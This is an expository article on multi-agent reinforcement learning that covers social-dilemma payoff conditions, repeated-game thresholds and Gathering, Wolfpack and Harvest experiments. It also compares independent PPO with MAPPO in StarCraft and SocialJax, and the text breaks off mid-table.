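# When independently trained learning agents cooperate or collude without being designed to

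## Games, learners and the usual finding of defection

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. When each agent has its own reward and learns separately, the agents tend to learn the selfish option even where they would all gain from cooperating, so they all end up with less than they could have had.

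Some well-known experiments came out differently. Simulated foragers left each other alone when food was plentiful, pricing programs settled on high prices, and bidding programs in some auctions kept their bids low. Nobody had built those agents to cooperate. Researchers disagree about whether they did cooperate and what sustained the behaviour. The answers depend on some game theory and on the details of how the agents learn.

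### The dilemma in a single round

A social dilemma is a game in which all players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each has a reason to defect. With two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting, four payoffs describe the game. Each player gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count the game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

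- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

A game with both greed and fear is a prisoner's dilemma. Chicken has only greed. In Stag Hunt, which has only fear, two hunters do best by hunting together, but a hunter left alone does badly. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends these conditions to games with unequal payoffs by applying them to each player separately.

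The standard example, which Leibo and colleagues also use, is the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. The player's own payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore dominates, since it earns 1 more whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3.

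In a gridworld, a simulated map on which agents move from square to square, no single action counts as cooperation. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, the rules agents use to choose actions from what they observe. They sort trained policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, play them against each other, and average the rewards to get empirical values for R, S, T and P. If those values satisfy the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

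### What repetition changes

Players who meet again and again can make today's move depend on yesterday's. Suppose the game never ends and each player weights a reward one round later by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and defecting for ever after. Against a partner who plays it, permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects collects 4 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

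3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so γ ≥ 1/3. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The threat is also credible, because a player facing permanent defection can do no better than defect. Most reinforcement learning experiments set γ at 0.9 or higher, so impatience alone rarely explains why agents fail to cooperate.

An agent needs a little memory to carry out such a threat. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies players with one-period memory, who see only what both did in the previous round. With four possible previous outcomes and two actions, each player has 16 deterministic policies. Three of these can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one: always defecting, a short-memory grim trigger that cooperates only after mutual cooperation, and Pavlov,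 which cooperates after both players made the same move. Agents with no memory cannot use conditional policies, so when two of them play the repeated game, its only equilibrium is the same as in a single round.

The threshold of 1/3 assumes that players never depart from their strategies, but learning agents do so deliberately in order to explore. If two players are fixed on the short-memory grim trigger but each choose at random in one round out of ten, each departs from its rule in one round out of twenty. Mutual cooperation then breaks down in about one round in ten. It resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a 1 in 400 chance per round. The two would both cooperate only about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a cooperative equilibrium can produce very little cooperation between agents that keep exploring.

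Learners may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, make this point about the Folk Theorem, the result that a long enough repeated game has equilibria supporting nearly any payoff that the players would individually accept. Permanent defection is always among those equilibria, so the outcome depends on how the players learn.

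### Learning beside another learner

An independent learner updates its own policy from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Many of the studies on cooperation and collusion use tabular Q-learning, which is simple enough to write on one line. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, its running estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s. After each step it observes a reward r and a new state s′ and corrects the one entry it has just used:

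Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the new estimate minus the old one, where the new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate. The agent usually acts ε-greedily so that it keeps trying alternatives. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. In the versions used by Leibo and colleagues and by Meylahn and Schäfer, the random pick can be the action with the highest estimate, so with two actions the agent departs from that action in only half of those rounds on average.

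For one agent in a fixed environment, theory guarantees under suitable conditions that these estimates approach the true values. That guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is also learning. Consider the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation, with γ = 0.9. Against a partner playing grim trigger, its correct value is 30, and defecting instead is worth 13. If the partner then learns to defect permanently, the correct value of the same entry drops to 9 and defecting is worth 10, so the agent's earlier experience now favours the wrong action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a study of where game theory and reinforcement learning correspond, lists treating other learners as a fixed environment among the correspondences that fail, because the convergence theorem's assumption of a fixed environment is false once the others learn. Independent learners may still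 settle into stable behaviour, but no general theorem predicts which behaviour that will be.

An agent without memory still learns to defect, because both actions lead to the same next state and defecting gives an immediate payoff that is higher by 1. Memory alone does not reverse this, since the partner must also respond in the right way. Wolfe and Plotkin measure that response by the partner's degree of reciprocity, which is its chance of cooperating after a cooperation minus its chance after a defection. In their model, which averages payoffs over endless repetition without discounting, a player gains from cooperating more often only if the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds the cost of cooperation divided by its benefit to the partner. In the standard game this ratio is again 1/3. Partners who always cooperate and partners who always defect both have a degree of zero, so a selfish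 learner moves towards defection against either.

Their simulations also show that the outcome can depend on whether agents learn at the same rate. In a population of 2,500 learners, each shifting its strategy in the direction that most improved its own payoff, a common learning rate led everyone to unconditional defection. When individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, the population instead approached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. The slow learners had stayed reciprocal long enough for reciprocity to become advantageous. The result is a reason not to treat defection as inevitable, but it doesn't predict how any particular algorithm will behave, because these learners know their exact payoff gradients and ordinary reinforcement learners don't.

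### What counts as cooperative design

Cooperative design covers anything built in to produce cooperation, such as shared rewards, added social preferences, communication, or learning rules that shape a partner's learning. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), for example, some agents receive a bonus when their peers do well, and others are penalised for earning more or less than their peers. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of "learning-aware" methods. In one, an agent calculates how its behaviour will change its partner's next update, and in the other, it plans over a horizon long enough to contain many of those updates.

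An agent that receives only its own reward can still be designed to cooperate. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* by adding a term to the agent's value estimates that stands in for the partner's benefit.

The discount factor, learning rate, exploration schedule, memory length, network size, amount of food on a map and number of available prices do not count as designing for cooperation. Every experiment has to set these somehow, and a setting may favour cooperation by accident. Tuning is a borderline case. Morri and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues both chose the settings of their independent baselines by how much the agents earned together, which favours settings that lead to cooperation. Those baselines still scored poorly, as shown below.

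### What independent learners scored in 2026

As a baseline, the two studies use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and limits the size of each change. Each agent runs its own copy. The studies' larger games fall into two types described in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). In a public goods dilemma, somebody must give something up to provide a resource that everyone enjoys, and in a commons dilemma, individual consumption depletes a shared resource.

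Clean Up is a public goods game. Agents earn 1 for eating an apple and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples stop growing when waste fills it. CleanUp-Lite is a two-player version on a grid of 4 by 5 squares. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so a patch stays bare once agents have eaten all its apples. Escape Room has no map. An agent waiting at the door earns 10 only if at least three of the five agents pull a lever at the same time, and each agent that pulls loses 1.

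| Game (number of agents) | Independent PPO, joint return | For comparison | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (2) | 2 ± 0 | 6, the optimum | Morri and colleagues |
| Stag Hunt (2) | 4 ± 0 | 8, the optimum | Morri and colleagues |
| Traveler's Dilemma (2) | 14 ± 4 | 20, the optimum | Morri and colleagues |
| CleanUp-Lite (2) | 14 ± 5 | 18 ± 5, PPO with a cooperative partner | Morri and colleagues |
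| Escape Room (5) | −0.3 ± 0.4 | 17, the optimum | Mohamed and colleagues |
| Clean Up (5) | 248 ± 198 | 1,530 ± 289, agents rewarded for the others' returns | Mohamed and colleagues |
| Commons Harvest (7) | 211 ± 2 | 744 ± 128, agents that weigh the others' returns with their own | Mohamed and colleagues |

In this prisoner's dilemma, which has the standard payoffs, a joint return of 2 means that both agents always defect. Morri and colleagues also paired PPO with other partners. Against an agent that always favoured cooperation, PPO earned 3.7 per round and its partner earned 0.7. Against an agent that answered defection with a spell of defection and then returned to cooperating, the pair earned a joint 5.99 out of a possible 6. So the same selfish algorithm can learn to cooperate when its partner punishes defection, but two copies of PPO learning together did not come to punish each other's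 defection in this way. Weis and colleagues saw the same collapse into defection among agents that trained only against one another and could observe the entire history of a 100-round game.

Other rows fit the usual finding of defection less well. In Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, and hunting together is an equilibrium even in one round, so the lost half of the joint return is a failure to coordinate. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers are equal, each player receives that number. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting by one always gives a higher reward than matching, until both players are at 2 with a joint return of 4. PPO stopped at a joint return of 14, well short of the optimum but far above the only one-round equilibrium. In CleanUp-Lite,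 the difference between 14 and 18 is within the spread of the runs, and another independent learner, soft actor-critic, matched a method trained on the sum of both rewards, so the PPO row is weak evidence about independent learning in general.

The gaps are wider in the larger games, for which Mohamed and colleagues report 95 per cent intervals over eight training runs. Plain PPO agents never learned to pull the lever in Escape Room and rarely cleaned the river in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, they ate their apples at step 46 on average, compared with step 349 for the most productive group. But the poorest PPO agent earned about 28 and the poorest member of the most productive group about 3, so a high joint return does not necessarily mean that everyone is better off. In a control, the researchers only rescaled each agent's own reward, without adding information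 about other agents, and the agents earned 302 instead of 211. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from how well PPO learns at a given reward scale.

Joint return can also rise for reasons that have little to do with restraint. In the Harvest experiments that *Gossip Agents* (2026) recounts, independent learners first stripped the field of apples, and returns collapsed. Returns later recovered because the agents learned to knock one another out of play with a beam, which left fewer agents to eat the apples as they regrew.

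### Three questions for every case

A good score or a peaceful-looking group can thus come about in quite different ways, and three questions help to tell them apart.

Agents that behave well are cooperating only if they still have a conflict of interest, which means the four payoff conditions must hold at the settings under which they behaved well. If food grows faster than anyone can eat it, an agent gains nothing by attacking a rival, so it gives up nothing by leaving the rival alone. This may have been the case for the peaceful foragers in the gridworld game Gathering.

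For cooperation to be an equilibrium that the agents' policies can express, the agents need enough memory to tell a cooperative past from a defection, a discount factor above the relevant threshold, and a response that makes defection unprofitable. Q-learners that settle on Pavlov may meet these conditions. If memoryless learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, something other than an equilibrium must be sustaining their cooperation, because they can't respond to past defections.

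Agents may cooperate only because they have failed to find a profitable deviation. To check, researchers can freeze one agent's policy, with its learning and exploration switched off, and compute or train the best reply to it. If the best reply is to defect, the cooperation lasts only until the partner finds that reply, which a longer search or a better algorithm could make possible. Much of the argument over high prices between Q-learning sellers is about whether a profitable undercutting move was available.

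## Gathering and Wolfpack: less aggression when food is plentiful

The best-known case of independent learners leaving each other alone comes from Gathering, one of two games Leibo and colleagues built to study sequential social dilemmas. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back a fixed number of steps after being picked. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the rival, removing it from the game for a fixed number of steps. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's reward, so the only reason to tag is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

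The learners were deep Q-networks, which follow the Q-learning rule given above but estimate the values with a neural network, because a gridworld has too many possible views for a table. Each agent had its own network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It saw a window reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 squares to either side, and chose among eight actions. Its exploration rate fell from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, and γ was 0.99. Training lasted 40 million steps, divided into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The policy depended only on the current view, so an agent could not respond to a past attack unless its effects were still visible.

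The researchers varied how long apples took to regrow and how long a tagged agent was removed from the game. Slower regrowth made food scarcer, while longer removal increased the tagged agent's loss and gave its rival more time alone on the map. They measured aggression by the beam-use rate, the number of beam actions divided by the time both agents were in play.

Agents became highly aggressive when trained with slow regrowth or long removals, and less aggressive with fast regrowth or short removals. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes this for general readers as peaceful coexistence when there are enough apples. The differences appeared early and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of beam use, the rate almost always rose.

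### Sorting the settings by their payoffs

Leibo and colleagues applied the payoff check described earlier to each combination of regrowth time and removal time to find out which ones posed a dilemma. They took the cooperative policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defecting policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals.

Most combinations that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, though the researchers plot the games by greed and fear without giving a count. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and collect all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents take turns tagging each other, so each gets some. The plots for the two games also include combinations that were not dilemmas, either because mutual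 cooperation did not beat mutual defection or because neither greed nor fear was present.

A weakness of the method is that the two sets of policies differ in foraging and everything else their training environments taught them, as well as in aggression. Later studies avoided this problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, reused Gathering but produced more and less cooperative policies by varying how much weight an agent gave to the other's reward. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applies the payoff check to language-model agents whose prompts differ only in an instruction to care about the group or about their own score.

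### When tagging pays

In this hypothetical example, the incentive to tag depends on the food supply. Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.5 apples a step, and two peaceful agents share the apples equally. To tag its rival, an agent must spend five steps aiming, during which it picks nothing. The rival is then removed for 25 steps.

If apples arrive at 0.4 a step, two peaceful agents pick 0.2 each. A tagger that spends five steps aiming gives up 5 × 0.2 = 1 apple. With its rival removed for 25 steps, it picks 0.4 a step instead of 0.2 and gains 5 apples, so it ends up 4 ahead. If the removal lasted only five steps, it would gain 1 apple and break even, which fits the finding that short removals made agents less aggressive. If apples arrive at 1 a step or faster, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, so the tagger loses 2.5 apples while aiming and gains nothing from removing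 its rival.

The same assumptions give all four payoffs over 60 steps. An agent has time to tag a peaceful rival twice. If both agents tag, they take turns and each removes the other once. Whenever one agent is aiming or out of the game, the other picks apples alone.

| Apples arriving per step | R: both peaceful | T: only this agent tags | P: both tag | S: only the rival tags | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
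| 0.4 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 4 | No dilemma: the total is always 24 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 25 | 15 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.0 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 5 | Stag Hunt |

When 0.4 apples appear per step, one agent can pick them all, so tagging moves apples from one agent to the other without wasting any. If each tag wasted a little, this would become a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.8 apples per step, tagging wastes a lot, because an agent on its own leaves 0.3 apples per step unpicked. The tagger still gets 1 more apple than it would if neither agent tagged, but the pair together gets 18 fewer.

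The gain from tagging first disappears at about 0.83 apples per step. Above that rate, T is lower than R, so greed is gone and an agent facing a peaceful rival does best by staying peaceful, even in a single round. Fear remains, because an agent facing a tagger gets 15 by tagging back and 5 by staying peaceful.

This suggests that abundance removes the temptation to defect, rather than leading agents to cooperate despite it. Leibo and colleagues say much the same about their most plentiful settings, where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them and there was "no motivation to defect". Faster regrowth is also a different kind of change from altering the size of the rewards. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that a prisoner's dilemma keeps its strategic character under any payoffs that preserve the inequalities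 for greed and fear. Faster regrowth can reverse one of those inequalities.

The argument is weaker for settings in between, where the payoffs may still form a prisoner's dilemma. If they do, agents that tag less than is profitable would be showing something closer to cooperation, though they might also just be bad at tagging.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the second game, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, gets a reward. Each wolf gets a larger reward from a joint capture than from capturing the prey alone. The cooperative policy is to hunt together, and the defecting policy is to hunt alone. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves per capture.

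Larger team rewards and larger capture radii both led to more wolves per capture. The wolves learned two ways to hunt together. Either they met first and then went after the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

Raising the team reward is similar to adding food in Gathering, because both make the cooperative policy more rewarding for the individual. Suppose a lone capture takes 20 steps and waiting for a partner adds 10. If the wolves do not compete for the same prey, waiting yields more reward per step once the team reward exceeds 1.5 times the lone reward. The effect of the capture radius is harder to interpret, because a larger radius counts more distant wolves as participants, so the measure of cooperation can rise even if the wolves move as before.

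The payoff matrices for Wolfpack included all three classic dilemmas, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Some later versions remove the conflict of interest. *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL* (2024) uses one in which a capture requires at least two predators, so hunting alone earns nothing and the predators only have to coordinate.

### Patience, experience and network size

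In the third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the learners instead of the games, varying the discount factor, the network size, and the number of past transitions stored for training each network (100,000 or 1,000,000).

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More tagging | More lone hunting |
| Larger batch of experience | Less tagging | Less lone hunting |
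| Larger network | More tagging | Less lone hunting |

The effect of the discount factor is evidence against the idea that the prospect of retaliation kept the foragers peaceful in Gathering, as it can in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If it had, more patient agents should have tagged less, but they tagged more. The researchers' explanation is that tagging works like an investment, in which an agent gives up apples at first and gains apples later. In the example with 0.4 apples a step, the later gain is worth 4.2 apples at the start of aiming if γ is 0.99, and the loss is worth 1.0. If γ is 0.9, the gain is worth 1.1 and the loss 0.8. This explanation covers only Gathering, and the paper gives no reason why patient wolves should hunt alone more often.

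A larger batch gives each agent more experience of the other's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps the agent aim it. In Wolfpack, it helps the wolves coordinate.

Of these changes, only network size had opposite effects in the two games. In Gathering, defection is harder to learn, because tagging requires aiming at a moving target, while picking apples hardly requires attention to the other agent. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder, because a wolf that hunts alone can ignore its partner. The larger networks learned the harder behaviour in each game. Payoff matrices don't capture this effect because they compare finished policies and leave out how hard each was to learn.

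Leibo and colleagues report that larger networks tagged more often at every level of scarcity they tried. Some of the restraint that smaller networks showed in the peaceful settings was therefore a failure to learn an effective attack, and better learners would probably show less of it.

### Peace that ended with further learning

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a companion experiment that followed what happens as learning continues. It put larger groups of independent deep Q-networks into the Harvest game mentioned earlier, in which apples grow back only near other apples.

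For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful because the agents were poor at collecting them. The agents got no benefit from the beam and soon stopped using it. Once they were good enough to exhaust the apples, they learned that tagging a rival with the beam left more apples for themselves. They began doing this when apples were very scarce, but with more training they tagged one another "in situations of greater and greater abundance".

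Perolat and colleagues also extended the payoff check to larger groups. They used a Schelling diagram, which plots the average return of taggers and non-taggers against the number of agents that did not tag. After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers however many others tagged, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The average return, however, was highest when seven agents did not tag.

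This does not contradict the result from Gathering, where each apple returns after a fixed time regardless of what happens around it. In Harvest, a spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10 per cent chance per step of growing a new one, and a spot with none nearby has no chance. A rival's picking can therefore reduce later harvests even when there is plenty to eat now. Abundance removes the incentive for aggression only if the rival's picking doesn't reduce what an agent can collect, now or later.

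Crowding has a similar effect. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained independent learners in Commons Harvest while gradually adding players. All five training runs kept good joint returns with two to four players, and returns collapsed with five to seven. An agent that picks an apple keeps the whole benefit and bears only a share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

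The same study shows why it matters to check the payoffs before calling good behaviour cooperation. In Externality Mushrooms, agents choose between mushrooms that feed only the eater and mushrooms that feed everyone. Willis and colleagues found that the game wasn't a social dilemma, although it looks like one. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a purely selfish agent did better in the long run by eating the kind that feeds everyone.

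### Gathering and scarcity in 2026

Recent work tends to use these games for other purposes, and Willis and colleagues list a systematic test of resource scarcity as future work. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for ten agents in Gathering, with regrowth and removal times of 25 steps. The best programs divided the map into territories without any aggression and collected a combined 4.59 apples per step. A simple program that always walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29. Not firing was therefore only a small part of the best programs' success, and much of their gain came from keeping agents from chasing the same apples.

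These programs are not evidence about independent learners, because all ten agents ran the same code and the language model was instructed to maximise their average reward. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) notes that sharing a program replaces the individual dilemma with a joint scheduling problem.

Experiments on scarcity among language-model agents have had mixed results. In *The Energy Society* (2026), halving the number of available jobs did not hurt every agent, and two of the five took on more hard jobs and handled them better. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that individual reinforcement learning made agents more likely to overload a shared resource when it was scarce, which is closer to the result from Gathering.

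## Independent PPO: strong in team games, selfish in mixed-motive ones

Two copies of independent PPO always defected in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and larger groups rarely cleaned the river in Clean Up. But the same algorithm does very well on benchmarks in which a team has to win a battle or score a goal together. Every member of the team receives the same reward in these benchmarks, so no agent can gain at a teammate's expense. The strong results are therefore not evidence that selfish learners cooperate.

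### The clipped objective

PPO trains two neural networks. The policy gives each available action a probability, and the critic estimates the discounted reward that will follow from what the agent now observes. After collecting a batch of experience, PPO adjusts the policy to increase

L = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)],

where E is the average over the batch.

- A is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. In its simplest form it is r + γV(z′) − V(z), where r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate, and z and z′ are the observations before and after the action. Most versions also add the same difference from later steps, with weights that shrink at each step.
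- ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. It starts at 1.
- The clip function holds ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. A common value of c is 0.2.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.25 and its advantage was 2. Raising the probability to 0.30 brings ρ to 1.2 and raises the action's contribution from 2 to 2.4. Above 0.30 the clipped term stays at 2.4, so raising the probability further gains nothing on this batch. With an advantage of −2, PPO lowers the probability instead, and gains nothing by going below 0.20. The minimum matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If the probability of this bad action has risen to 0.375, the unclipped term is −3 and the clipped term is −2.4. The objective uses the smaller term, −3, which still changes with the probability, so PPO still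 has an incentive to lower the probability.

In independent PPO, each agent applies this objective to its own actions, with a critic that sees only what that agent observes. It is usually compared with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose critic also receives information about the whole game during training. The name "independent" does not specify whether each agent gets its own reward or a team reward, or whether it has its own networks. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) defines the method with an individual reward and separate networks for every agent. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which made independent PPO popular, used a team reward, and all agents shared one policy network and one critic network.

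### Win rates in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. In 2020 many researchers favoured methods that use central information during training, such as QMIX, which combines the agents' individual value estimates into a value for the whole team. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO beat both QMIX and MAPPO on three difficult maps. It also generally did better than independent Q-learning.

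In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) then tested independent PPO, MAPPO and QMIX on 23 maps, using the same size of tuning search for each method. The table gives median win rates in per cent.

| Map | Independent PPO (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues) | MAPPO (same comparison) | Independent PPO (Yu and colleagues) | MAPPO (Yu and colleagues) | QMIX (Yu and colleagues) |
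|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9.0 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

The map 3m is easy. In corridor, six units must block a narrow passage against 24 attackers. MAPPO won none of these battles in the 2020 comparison, which took its MAPPO figures from other researchers' work, and all of them in 2021. Its earlier failure therefore probably came from implementation or tuning, and the early claim that independent critics are better than central ones doesn't hold up. Independent PPO did come close to MAPPO on most maps, though some of its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on 6h_vs_8z.

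The pattern was similar in other team games. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, independent PPO scored 24.00 on average with two players, against 23.89 for MAPPO. With five players it scored 20.75 against 23.04, so the central critic helped more in the larger team. In football exercises, every agent already observes the full state, so the two methods do not differ. In one exercise with three attackers, PPO scored in 88 per cent of attempts and QMIX in 8 per cent.

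Both groups suspected that PPO works well here because it limits how quickly teammates' policies change. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the clipping and got poor results on all six maps they tried, and lowering the learning rate instead did not restore performance. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO often did worse with a clipping range of 0.2 or more, or when it reused each batch too many times. Slower change would make it easier to learn alongside another learner, but clipping only affects the size of a policy change, so it equally steadies agents that are learning to defect.

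### Maps that agents could win without looking

A high win rate on SMAC also turned out to require less coordination than it seemed. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents whose policies received only the time step and the agent's identity number. The agents could not see allies or enemies, so they could only play back a learned sequence of actions.

With MAPPO training, these blind agents did as well as sighted ones on four of the maps, including 3s5z and 2s3z. They also won often on 27m_vs_30m, though sighted agents did much better there. Blind agents can do well because each SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places and the battles involve little randomness, so each agent can learn its part of a fixed routine without needing to respond to its teammates.

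But the blind agents failed on corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m, whether they were trained with MAPPO or QMIX. The first three are the difficult maps on which independent PPO had beaten QMIX in 2020. So the criticism counts more against the benchmark as a whole than against the most striking results for independent PPO.

Ellis and colleagues built a new version, SMACv2, with random teams and starting positions. Blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. Independent PPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, winning roughly half their battles when the sides were equal in number and very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies. Independent critics therefore worked about as well as central ones even when agents had to use their observations.

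Independent PPO is still a serious baseline for team problems, but results from 2026 show that it is not reliably the best choice. In *TABX* (2026), a new battle simulator, independent PPO and MAPPO both do well in most scenarios, and independent PPO is ahead in three of them. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), MAPPO did better on a redistribution problem across a network of centres, with an average final reward of −5.68 compared with −17.81 for independent PPO.

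### What a shared reward changes

None of this contradicts the usual finding that independent learners defect. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so a learner that follows the gradient of its own reward cooperates less and less.

If both players instead receive the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when only one cooperates and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating now adds 2 to a player's reward whatever the partner does, so it is the dominant choice and the same learner moves towards it. The learner is as selfish as before, but its own reward now includes the 3 that the partner gains from the learner's cooperation. In terms of the payoff conditions, R is 6, T and S are both 4, and P is 2, so there is no greed or fear and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

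The same reasoning applies to long games with many agents. Let J be the team's expected return, which depends on the policies of all the agents. Since the agents choose separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent, and only one of those terms depends on agent i's parameters θᵢ. The gradient of J with respect to those parameters is therefore

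∇J = E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) Q(h, a)].

Here πᵢ is agent i's policy, aᵢ its action and hᵢ its history of observations and actions. Q(h, a) is the team's expected return given all agents' histories and actions.

An independent learner has no access to Q(h, a), only to its own critic. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proved that the expected gradient is the same with either kind of critic once both have converged, because the local critic then equals the central one averaged over what the other agents may have seen and done. In expectation, each agent's update is then its own part of the gradient of the team's return J, so together the updates increase J. With individual rewards, agent i instead follows the gradient of its own return Jᵢ, and in general there is no single quantity that all the agents are improving.

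The proof assumes converged critics that see histories. In practice, MAPPO's critic often sees the full state of the game, and PPO's clipping and estimation errors also depart from the proof's assumptions. The proof still helps to explain why independent PPO and MAPPO often perform alike. It also means that success in StarCraft is no evidence of how agents will behave when they keep their own rewards, as do the foragers in Gathering or PPO sellers setting prices.

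### The same gridworlds under both rewards

If the calculation is right, changing only the reward should change the behaviour. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in nine gridworlds in *SocialJax*. They trained independent PPO once with individual rewards and once with a common reward, and designed a measure of cooperation for each game to report alongside the returns.

In Coins, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In Coop Mining, an agent earns 1 for mining iron alone, while two to four agents who mine gold together earn 8 each. In Mushrooms, a blue mushroom rewards every agent except the one that eats it. In Gift Refinement, tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away. In the Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when two agents meet, their collections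 determine their payoffs. The three Harvest games differ in whether walls divide the apples and how many entrances there are to guard.

| Game | Mean return: individual reward | Mean return: common reward | Measure of cooperation | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 164 ± 0 | Own-colour coins collected | 101 | 164 |
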